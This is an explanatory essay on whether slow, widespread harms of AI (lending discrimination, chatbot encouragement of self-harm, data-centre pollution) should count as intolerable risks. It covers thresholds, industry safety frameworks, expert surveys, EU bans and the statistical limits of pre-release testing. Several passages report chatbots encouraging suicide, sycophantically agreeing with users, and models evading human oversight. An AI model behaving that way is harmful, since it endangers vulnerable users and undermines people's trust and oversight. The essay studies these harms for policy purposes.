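# Unacceptable societal impacts of AI models, and when they can be assessed

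## What downstream impacts are and how they entered the debate on AI thresholds

A downstream impact of an AI model is an effect on people, groups or the environment that arises when companies build the model into products and people use them. Many such effects are trivial or welcome, but some may be bad enough to count as intolerable. Policy documents use that word for risks so severe that nobody should develop or deploy the model unless its developer first reduces the risk to an adequate level. The main candidates are large-scale discrimination, encouragement of self-harm and environmental damage. All three can result from ordinary use by very many people, without malicious actors or a single catastrophic event.

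Since 2023, governments and AI companies have been trying to agree on thresholds for severe risks. A threshold is a limit set in advance that triggers a stated action when crossed, such as more testing, restriction or withdrawal. Most existing thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A newer question is whether thresholds should also cover slow and widely spread harms.

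### From developer to affected person

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, a small number of well-resourced organisations develop the best models, while many smaller ones build products on top of them for particular markets. This separation between model developers and product builders considerably affects how harm arises.

For example, a developer might train a general-purpose language model, which a software firm connects to credit files and sells to banks as a scoring tool. The user is the loan officer who reads the score. The applicant has never used the model, but the score can affect whether they get the loan. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also uses credit scoring as its example of discrimination through a model. In that example, the model's predictions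 contribute to illegal unequal treatment, and members of a group lose financial opportunities on a large scale.

No one in this chain has all the information. The developer knows the model but not the applicants. The software firm knows what data it gives the model but may not know which loans the bank approved. The officer sees one file at a time, and a rejected applicant cannot tell how others with similar finances fared. A gap between groups becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions by group, after the bank has already made them.

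With a chatbot, the causal chain is shorter because the user and the affected person are usually the same, and the evidence may be in conversation logs that only the product maker holds. The link between use and harm is looser for environmental damage. People who live beside a power station that supplies a data centre may not use any AI product, and each query causes only a tiny share of the pollution.

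Tracing a harm back up the chain is difficult too. According to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), current knowledge of how development choices lead to unfair results downstream is limited. The paper therefore recommends that model providers study the link and disclose whom they serve, or at least release enough information for outside researchers to do that work.

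People at different points in a model's development and use may not even agree on what the problem is. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently. A developer may regard it as an obstacle to adoption. A firm adapting the model may blame training data that the developer never disclosed. For the user, the problem may be relying too much on the answers, and for a news organisation, a general loss of public trust.

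### Risk and the kinds of threshold

Raman and colleagues define risk in the usual way, by the likelihood of a bad outcome and the severity of the harm if it happens. For products with a very large public, likelihood needs some unpacking. The US Food and Drug Administration, they note, works with three quantities when it evaluates medical devices in clinical trials: how likely the device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. The same arithmetic carries over to a chatbot:

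expected injuries = chance of a dangerous reply × chance that such a reply leads to injury × number of conversations

Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in a million contains a dangerous reply and that one such reply in a thousand leads to an injury. A product with ten thousand conversations a day would then produce an injury about once in 270 years, and a product with a billion would produce one every day. The model and the severity of each injury are the same in both cases, but more conversations lead to more injuries. This is why the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, includes the number of registered users in its criteria for designating a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk.

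Thresholds measure different things, so they can be checked at different times. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, roughly what Raman and colleagues considered the frontier in early 2025. Such a threshold is easy to state, and anyone with the training records can apply it before release, but it is crude. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, recommends compute at best as a first filter, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

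A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example. In August 2026, the company concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its safety framework, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Testers could look for these capabilities in-house, without waiting for an attack. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds the most common type, but acknowledges that, used alone, they may miss how people will use a system after deployment, which can change its effect on society.

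An outcome threshold concerns harm in the world, such as a rate of injury or a gap between groups. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing how often different demographic groups get a given result. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, they write, typically indicates little disparity, provided that auditors also check people who belong to several groups at once. If a bank approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 42 per cent from another, the ratio is 0.7, which is outside that range. Calculating it requires data on real decisions about real applicants. Companies use the term "outcome-based" thresholds differently. As the Forum describes them, citing Meta, these start from a catastrophic result that has not happened and a scenario of misuse, and the developer then tests whether the model could uniquely enable that scenario.

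Some specialists would prefer to limit risk directly, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have long records of well-understood failures. The Forum's brief says risk thresholds are hard to apply for now because advanced AI has no such history and because it is difficult to model how people and software interact.

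In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Writing on behalf of Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the exchange of data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but listed drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. He also observed that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which a model learns, among other things, to be a helpful and harmless assistant. This is a serious gap for downstream harm, because two models with identical loss could answer a suicidal user very differently.

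### The promise made in Seoul

The idea of committing to limits in advance predates all of these examples. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described companies specifying risk thresholds beforehand, attaching safeguards to each, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards were missing. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies publicly promised to do something similar. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.

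Much of the later debate stems from a phrase in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). The companies voluntarily undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They were to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model.

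Under this wording, "intolerable" could cover more than weapons. It allowed companies to define thresholds by deployment context as well as by capability, and required them to assess risks across a model's whole life. The only explicit mention of societal risks, however, was in a list of good practices, as a research priority for the companies.

Governments used the term more narrowly the next day. Twenty-seven nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives as examples of severe risk models that help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. It refers to harm from AI to energy supplies and the environment only once, where the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, mentions low-power chips as a way to reduce it. Otherwise it presents climate change and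 energy security as problems that AI might help to solve.

The companies' own frameworks took the narrower approach, and the industry has explained why. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), these frameworks suit risks where the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, a credible path leads to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

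Slow harms fit these criteria badly. Discrimination existed before computers, so it is rarely "net new", and it builds up one decision at a time. A death by suicide is irreversible, but deaths linked to chatbots happen one at a time and in different places. Emissions accumulate over years. Companies may still address such harms elsewhere. The Forum notes that many developers have broader risk policies, and it treats the frameworks as an extra layer for extreme cases. But it is the frameworks that contain the promise to hold back a model.

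Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* calls the frameworks a welcome first step but criticizes them for differing in scope, using unclear methods and lacking real external accountability. Specialists had no ready alternative. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in the months after Seoul for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and wrote that it was unclear which thresholds to choose and how to set them.

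### Two Berkeley papers

Researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to work out what "intolerable" should cover. They held a roundtable on 12 November 2024, and Barrett and colleagues published a working paper the same month. According to a later summary by Raman and colleagues, the paper defined intolerable risks by categories of capability that malicious users might exploit, and excluded other unacceptable uses, impacts and limitations of AI.

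The draft received comments by email and at a virtual workshop on 16 December. The final version, which Raman and colleagues published in February 2025, took a different position. Its definition of intolerable risk covers inequality, economic loss and severe harm to human rights, and it includes unintended harm that arises from a chain of related events. Its eight risk categories now include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

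Raman and colleagues give several reasons for the change. They argue that a narrow focus on advanced and at times futuristic capabilities draws attention away from existing hazards, and that it leaves out long-term effects, such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic norms, and the industry's responsibility for them. They also expect the most probable insidious risks to come from the cumulative effect of systems in critical domains. They base this forecast on their workshops and on policy developments such as the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They do not claim to have found a model that crosses the threshold for intolerable risk. They describe even AI-generated misinformation, which they treat as a severe present problem, as arguably not yet intolerable.

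Both sides in the disagreement with industry accept that judgements about social harm vary with culture and history. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an advantage of the existing frameworks that they address dangers most jurisdictions already recognise, whereas cultural factors may affect how people see other AI risks. Raman and colleagues conclude from the same variation that companies should not set the tolerances alone. They write that unequal performance across groups can cause deep resentment where a group has a particular history of mistreatment, and that a regulator has to take this into account.

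The wider definition brought in all three harms but gave them unequal status. Discrimination, meaning systematically worse treatment of some groups when a model informs decisions or provides a service, has its own category and proposed threshold.

Raman and colleagues classify encouragement of self-harm, where a chatbot urges or supports a user's wish to hurt themselves, as "toxicity", together with hate speech and illegal sexual imagery. They cite press coverage of a man who died by suicide after exchanges with a chatbot. The coverage rests on his widow's account, and a single case like this cannot establish that the chatbot caused the death. Their threshold for toxicity also fits the example poorly. It applies when a model complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or when its output is "strongly linked to, or responsible for, inciting large-scale physical violence" or violating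 human rights. Many separate suicides might not meet it, since none would be violence against others.

The paper excludes environmental harm from its scope, chiefly the energy and water used and the carbon emitted in training and running models. A footnote says that the risk "cannot be dismissed" and recommends tracking those quantities. It adds that anyone who wanted to call the risk intolerable would have to address the common argument that the benefits offset the harm. Elsewhere, though, the paper includes environmental impacts among the effects that thresholds should take into account.

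The question remained open after Berkeley. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door sessions where participants were still trying to build a shared understanding of which risks are unacceptable and to find diplomatic routes to measurable, enforceable red lines.

Timing is part of the problem. Raman and colleagues insist that policy should prevent intolerable harm rather than rely on safeguards that respond to it afterwards. Yet their threshold for discrimination relies in part on regular audits of outcome rates, which auditors can compare only once a system has been making or shaping decisions for some time. Tests before release can also miss rare harms. With the invented figures above, ten thousand trial conversations would have a 99 per cent chance of containing no dangerous reply. When a developer decides whether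 to release a new model, the only record of harm in real use comes from earlier models, which may differ from the new one in important ways.

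## How an impact comes to be judged intolerable

To call an impact intolerable, someone has to decide which harm to count, how to count it and how much of it is too much. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long made such decisions. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine how the regulators' methods could apply to AI. They focus on public safety and security but think the tools would probably work for many other harms to society. For discrimination, self-harm and pollution, several of the decisions depend on values as much as on measurement.

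### From a named outcome to a limit

An assessor starts by describing the outcome specifically enough to measure it. "AI bias" is too vague, but "a lender's model refuses creditworthy applicants from a minority more often than similar applicants from the majority" identifies the people, the decision and the loss. Raman and colleagues recommend writing scenarios of this kind, starting with a limited number because a complete set is extremely difficult to produce. They also say that the fewer types of harm an assessor has analysed, the stricter the limit on harm should be. This makes sense if unexamined routes to harm also add to the total.

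The next choice is the unit of harm, and it can reverse the verdict. Here are three invented cases, each covering one year and each assuming that the AI product really did cause the harm:

| Case | Deaths | Money lost | People whose rights were violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lending model wrongly refuses 200,000 minority applicants, who lose $5,000 each on average | 0 | $1 billion | 200,000 |
| A chatbot's encouragement leads to 12 suicides | 12 | Little | 12 |
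| Pollution from a data centre's power station shortens 12 lives and worsens the asthma of 50,000 people | 12 | Treatment costs | Disputed |

Someone who counts only deaths will find the lending model harmless and the other two products equally bad. The lending model does the most financial damage, but far less than the tens of billions of dollars that the Frontier Model Forum gives as an example of catastrophic damage. It also violates the most rights, though few people would consider a refused loan as grave as a death. A measure of quality of life would capture what it is like to live with asthma or to lose the chance of buying a home, which none of these three measures does. Raman and colleagues say more generally that people's appetite for risk may differ significantly depending on whether they measure quality of life or the number of lives lost.

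One solution is to measure all harms in a single unit. Koessler and colleagues argue that this would let a company divide its safety effort consistently between different risks. But somebody would have to decide how much an unlawful refusal counts in that unit. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred different risk thresholds for different types of harm to a single threshold for all unacceptable risks. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), the first option scored 1.22 on average and the second −0.67.

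The choice of units also involves ethical assumptions, which Koessler and colleagues say people rarely state. Limits based on likelihood and severity draw mostly on the principle of utility, since they add up harms and benefits across a population. But regulators can also account for fairness when they set these limits. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. A regulator could similarly set a lower limit for harm to children from chatbots.

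Once the assessor has a unit, they can grade severity. Raman and colleagues suggest bands, such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths, on a scale that might extend to ten million. They point to a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, which sorts AI incidents by tangible and intangible harm and generally uses a logarithmic scale. Each band on such a scale is several times as wide as the one below, which is convenient when outcomes range from a handful of deaths to millions but hides changes within a band. If the deaths caused by a chatbot rose from 12 a year to 90, it would stay in the same band.

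The period over which harm is counted also matters. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. At 12 deaths a year, the invented chatbot would take more than 80 years to cause 1,000 deaths, and they would still not be a single event.

Assessors can then estimate likelihood from historical data, models or expert judgement. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. The profile recommends that organisations base their estimates on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders, among other data.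 Assessors have to guess whether a biological attack will ever happen. For harm from ordinary use by hundreds of millions of people, a few cases may be close to certain, and the uncertainty is about the rate.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, as in the earlier calculation of a chatbot's expected injuries. This treats a certain loss of 10 lives as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000, which many people would not do. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators who limit fatalities more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected number of deaths. They can plot these pairs as a curve that shows how often an accident with a given number of deaths is allowed to happen. Large accidents must be much rarer than small ones. The slow harms are all at the frequent, small end of such a curve, which a regulator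 who worries mainly about disasters may not examine closely.

Setting the limit is the least technical step. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means lowering it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that this principle is vague and can stifle innovation.

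These numbers do not transfer well to AI, because a chatbot can have far more users than a power station has neighbours. If the nuclear figures describe the risk to each individual, applying them to a chatbot with 100 million users would permit 10,000 deaths a year at the upper limit and 100 at the lower. Schuett and colleagues found no favoured alternative. Their respondents gave similar, moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring the limit from the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02).

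Finally, thresholds should include a margin of safety, because the estimate may be wrong and the safeguards may fail. Raman and colleagues would set most thresholds where the increase in risk becomes "substantial", before it becomes severe. For open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall, they suggest setting the threshold well short of the dangerous capability, perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They also describe a statistical margin. Suppose the limit is 10 injuries per 100 million conversations, and a study estimates 6, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14. The estimate is below the limit, but the interval extends above it. A cautious regulator would treat that as a failure to show safety and ask for a larger sample, as Raman and colleagues recommend when the interval overlaps the limit.

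Where uncertainty remains high in fields such as healthcare or lending, they would let regulators prohibit particular uses before the risk becomes critical. For discrimination, that margin is more practical than one set as a fraction of human expertise. A developer could still sell the model for other uses while someone checks whether it treats borrowers fairly.

### Could two evaluators agree?

Raman and colleagues set a demanding test for any threshold. It should be specific enough that several evaluators with access to the same resources would reach the same verdict. Their own recommendations for the two social harms in their table are as follows, in shortened form:

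| Category | Outcome of concern | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Outputs that worsen bias and inequality on a large scale, especially in fields such as healthcare and credit | Evaluations for bias "exceed acceptable industry standards for fairness metrics" and there is a substantial disparity in outcomes or effectiveness. Regular audits compare outcome rates between demographic groups to find effects that build up |
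| Toxicity | Hate speech, sexual abuse imagery, or advice that leads users to harm themselves or others | The model complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or its output has a strong link to, or responsibility for, the incitement of large-scale violence or the violation of human rights |

Suppose two auditors receive the complete records of the bank that approved 60 per cent of one group and 42 per cent of another. The first compares approval rates and reports a substantial disparity, because the ratio of 0.7 is outside the range that Raman and colleagues suggest. The second looks at people who would have repaid and reports equal treatment, because the model approved 90 per cent of them in both groups. The overall rates differ because a smaller share of the second group would have repaid. Both auditors used a recognised kind of fairness metric, and the threshold does not specify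 which one to use.

The phrase "acceptable industry standards" causes a different problem, because a biased model may meet the standard if most lenders use biased models. That would conflict with Raman and colleagues' argument elsewhere that an existing, unmitigated risk cannot excuse a similar risk from AI.

"Substantial" is also unclear. Raman and colleagues define a substantial increase in capability as one that is more than detectable. With a million loan decisions, though, an auditor could detect a difference between approval rates of 60 and 59.5 per cent, which hardly anyone would call intolerable. They do warn that a statistically significant effect can be small. Their range for the ratio is more useful for judging discrimination, but it covers only one of the possible metrics.

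The first part of the toxicity threshold is easier to apply, because evaluators can send a model requests for illegal material and record whether it complies. They could still disagree about how many failures matter, because the threshold does not specify an acceptable failure rate. They could also disagree about which requests are illegal, because hate speech laws differ between countries.

The second part is much less certain. If a user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him, one evaluator might regard the conversation log as evidence of a strong link, while another might require evidence that he would have lived without the chatbot. They might also disagree about whether an individual suicide counts as a violation of human rights.

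Raman and colleagues present the table as a starting point. They say that its thresholds address only some of the risks in each category and that users would ideally add an explicit tolerance and an estimate of likelihood. For other categories they offer templates with blanks for the percentages. A completed version for lending might read: "Over any twelve months, among applicants who meet the same repayment criteria, the ratio of approval rates between any two groups with at least 5,000 applicants each must not fall below 0.8, counting the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval." Two auditors could apply this threshold in the same way. People could still object to the criteria, the number or the lack of protection for smaller groups, but they would have that argument before the audit.

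Experts seem to want thresholds that can be checked in this way. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored 1.56, the highest of all 98 statements. Expressing thresholds as numbers or ranges had less support, at 0.62.

### Stopping rules and legal bans

Existing rules avoid some of this difficulty by leaving out the calculation. NIST's framework, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, includes a rule that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently ..." when risk reaches unacceptable levels. Its examples are imminent negative impacts, situations where "severe harms are actually occurring", and the presence of catastrophic risks.

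The rule suits slow harms better than most company thresholds do, because nobody has to forecast a disaster or show that the harm is new. However, NIST's wording does not specify how severe the harm must be, how many people it must affect or how strong the evidence must be that the system caused it. The framework is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty under it for answering these questions in its own favour.

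The EU has gone further and put limits into law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned eight AI practices. It bans manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability to similar effect, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans building databases of faces scraped indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, emotion recognition at work and in education, using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Some of these bans have exceptions.

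A further ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording for adults, under which the ban applies if the image is realistic, the person is identifiable, and they have not given explicit consent to that specific use. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

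Here the unit is a violation of a person's rights, and the limit is effectively zero. A regulator does not need to count victims or prove psychological injury. The older ban on manipulation is harder to enforce because it requires actual or reasonably likely significant harm, which could lead to the same arguments about causation as the Berkeley threshold. No ban on the list covers energy use or emissions. The Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as "high-risk" and permits it subject to conditions.

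Some experts would like a similar ban for self-harm. At the closed session that The Future Society held in London in December 2025, 76 participants from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. One proposal was to prohibit AI systems from guiding, encouraging or reinforcing ideas of self-harm or suicide, particularly when the users are children, elderly or otherwise vulnerable. It had notable support but not full consensus. The ban would apply to what the system does, so an evaluator would not have to prove that a reply caused a death. But language models produce variable output, and no test can show that a model will never give a prohibited reply, so a regulator would probably have to decide what failure rate counts as compliance.

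### Do these harms belong in frontier safety frameworks?

The strongest argument for keeping the companies' frameworks narrow is that their methods suit some harms better than others. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the frameworks rely heavily on threat modelling, in which analysts trace how an attacker might use a model to reach a catastrophic result. They then identify the capabilities the attacker would need and test for them. This works for a chemical weapon but less well for a lending model, which has no attacker and whose effect depends on the applicants, the bank and the law. The Forum also stresses that extreme risks usually lack adequate warning signs, so companies may not have time to react. People have more chance to notice and correct slow harms, and ordinary product policies may be the right place to do it.

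In June 2025, every Forum member's framework covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. The Forum suggests using its four criteria to decide whether to add newly identified risks to this list.

Raman and colleagues object that narrow frameworks neglect existing hazards. They worry especially about current models combined with smaller, specialised AI tools that would never qualify as frontier models. They also want thresholds to cover lesser harms that compound. On this view, the difficulty of finding an attacker is a reason to add other methods to the frameworks, since nothing else commits a company to holding a model back.

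Whether these harms meet the Forum's criteria of severity and speed depends on how the criteria are applied. If severity is judged by single events, no individual suicide or refused loan will qualify, but some of these harms could if it is judged by everything a product does in a year and there are enough cases. A slow harm gives warning only if someone can see it, and rejected applicants and the general public usually cannot. The Forum's argument is therefore convincing where independent people monitor the product and can force a change. Elsewhere, the argument for including these harms is stronger, though a company would still need different tests for them than for weapons.

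### Can benefits outweigh an intolerable risk?

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks absolute and see no benefit that could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. One argument for this position is that the people who benefit are often not those who are harmed. Cheaper loans for the majority do nothing for the 200,000 people whom the invented lending model wrongly refused. Another is that a company about to release a product has a financial reason to exaggerate its benefits. Koessler and colleagues likewise value limits fixed in advance because they can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, although they note that such limits also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

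The case for trade-offs is clearest with the chatbot. Suppose it leads to 12 suicides a year but also persuades 40 other people who would otherwise have died to get help. Withdrawing it would then lead to more deaths overall. Someone who thinks in terms of rights might still object that the 12 did not agree to be sacrificed. A company would also need evidence for the 40 as good as the evidence for the 12, and incident reports don't record prevented deaths.

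Restrictions can also conflict with rights. According to The Future Society, some participants at the London session warned that overly broad limits on children's access to AI could violate their freedom of expression and association.

The disagreement is partly about when to weigh benefits. Koessler and colleagues treat benefits as a key consideration in setting the acceptable level of risk, along with the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty about all of these. Someone can weigh benefits when setting the limit and still refuse to weigh them again once a product has crossed it. Raman and colleagues leave room for this, since they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits below the intolerable level. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey also supported both a ceiling above which risks are unacceptable (1.25) and a duty to reduce risks that fall below it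 unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

Environmental harm does not fit neatly into the absolute position. Raman and colleagues require an answer to the argument about benefits for environmental harm, but not for discrimination. A possible reason is that every use of a model consumes some energy, so a limit of zero would ban AI, whereas a lender can at least aim not to discriminate illegally. The label "intolerable" is therefore applied to environmental harm only after weighing it against benefits, but appears to rule out that weighing for discrimination.

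### Who should set the limit?

Schuett and colleagues put this question to experts directly. They invited 379 people, mostly from a network of specialists who advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and 166 took part. Between 126 and 128 of them rated each of these options:

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
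| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | +1.08 |

The first option was the least popular statement in the survey. Respondents were also very concerned that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54) and that companies might downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, says that the final decision on how to weigh risks against benefits requires public debate and suitable governance structures.

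The best argument for giving companies a large role is that they know their systems and hold most of the data, so a limit written without them might be impossible to measure. Respondents wanted companies to provide input (1.12), but they gave higher scores to input from academic and research institutions (1.43) and civil society (1.28).

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, and only a government can enforce the limit on a company that disagrees. Affected people know what the harm is like, but some respondents doubted whether these people had enough technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully. That objection is weaker for discrimination than for cyberattacks, because a loan applicant does not need to understand a neural network to have a view on how much inequality in a lender's decisions is acceptable.

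A second survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), is relevant to this dispute but narrower in scope. It asked experts to rate 27 safety measures, including thresholds set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, with an immediate halt if a model crossed them. Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts, depending on the area of risk, agreed that this measure would effectively reduce the risk, and 97 per cent considered it technically feasible. The four areas of risk included harmful bias and discrimination, but environmental damage was not a separate category.

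The survey did not ask whether third parties need to set the thresholds, although Raman and colleagues cite the 51–78 per cent as agreement that they do. Respondents rated the whole package, so their answers do not show whether they cared more about the third party or about the halt. They were also told to assume that each measure was legally required and overseen by a competent regulator. Only 76 of the 303 people invited replied, and 7.9 per cent of those who did worked in industry. The result is useful evidence that independent thresholds could help under good conditions, but weak evidence about who has the right to choose them.

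Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey were more hesitant about automatic consequences. They were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule that would, for example, forbid deployment whenever a system exceeded a risk threshold, mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

Raman and colleagues propose that researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms are, that governments set the acceptable level, and that developers be required to show that their models stay within it. Participants in the London session discussed a similar scheme, in which governments would license private certifiers to check models against official limits. For the harms considered here, a certifier would need access to loan decisions, conversation logs or energy records from products already in use.

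## Why tests before release miss many of these harms

Loan decisions, conversation logs and energy records accumulate only once people use a product. Until then, a developer has to rely on tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's tests of ChatGPT. OpenAI ran each new version through fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff chat with it, and checked how it responded to malicious requests and to questions about subjects such as suicide. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with users' reactions to the old one.

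Tests before release catch many faults, but a product with hundreds of millions of users can cause a great deal of harm at rates too low for the tests to detect.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous reply. If the true failure rate is p, each conversation has a 1 − p chance of going well, and n independent conversations have a (1 − p)^n chance of all going well. The developer can exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is therefore where

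(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the developer can exclude only failure rates above 0.1 per cent.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each had one conversation a week, and 0.1 per cent of conversations produced a dangerous reply, there would be 1.2 million dangerous replies every week. Even a rate of one in a million would produce 1,200 a week, and ruling out that rate would take about 3 million tests without a single dangerous reply. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

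The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial, and they call the 3/n formula the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 test conversations involve a distressed teenager, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 5 per cent for that group.

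*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when researchers report no harm, readers ask how thoroughly they looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. Thoroughness also matters in chatbot tests, because software often grades the replies and can miss dangerous ones. If it recognises only half of them, 3,000 tests with no dangerous replies detected exclude only rates above 0.2 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Rewording 30 questions a hundred times each produces 3,000 tests, but they may reveal little more than the original 30.

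### Long conversations and unexpected uses

Many tests consist of one prompt and one reply, but some people talk to a chatbot for months. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its earlier replies influence its later ones. If a user says that his friends have turned against him and the chatbot mildly agrees, he may come back with a stronger version of the claim, and the chatbot's earlier agreement then influences its next reply. Testers can miss this escalation because each reply may not look alarming on its own.

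Testers cannot try every possible conversation. With ten plausible user messages at each turn, there are 1,000 possible three-turn conversations and 100 billion billion twenty-turn ones. Long use also gives a model more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being dangerous, someone who received 2,000 replies would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. The risk may be higher for vulnerable people, because they may keep returning to the subject on which the model is least reliable.

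Developers also have to guess what people will use a model for. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The company had not made this use a primary focus. Tests that were adequate for a tool that mostly wrote emails and code would become less informative as people used it differently, even if the model stayed the same.

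This guesswork is harder when the people who develop a model are not the ones who build the product. A developer can test a model on invented loan files but may not know which data a bank will supply, how the bank will combine the model's score with its own rules, or when loan officers will override it. Any of these could create or remove a gap between groups, so the bank's results could differ from the test's.

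### Harms that add up from small effects

Some harms involve no individual decision that a tester would mark as a failure. Suppose a lending model approves 60 per cent of majority applicants and 59 per cent of equally creditworthy minority applicants. In a test with 1,000 applicants from each group, a gap of one percentage point could easily arise by chance. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 40,000 applicants from each group. But if lenders who use the model receive 10 million minority applications a year, the gap means 100,000 more refusals.

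The ratio between the two approval rates is 0.98, well within the range that Raman and colleagues consider little disparity. People may disagree about whether 100,000 refusals are intolerable when the relative gap is so small. After a test on 1,000 files, though, the developer would not know that the gap existed.

Before a model is released, engineers can measure how much electricity it uses for one reply, but the total environmental damage is hard to predict. It depends on how many replies people ask for and which power stations supply the data centres, and both can change after release.

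### Feedback and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

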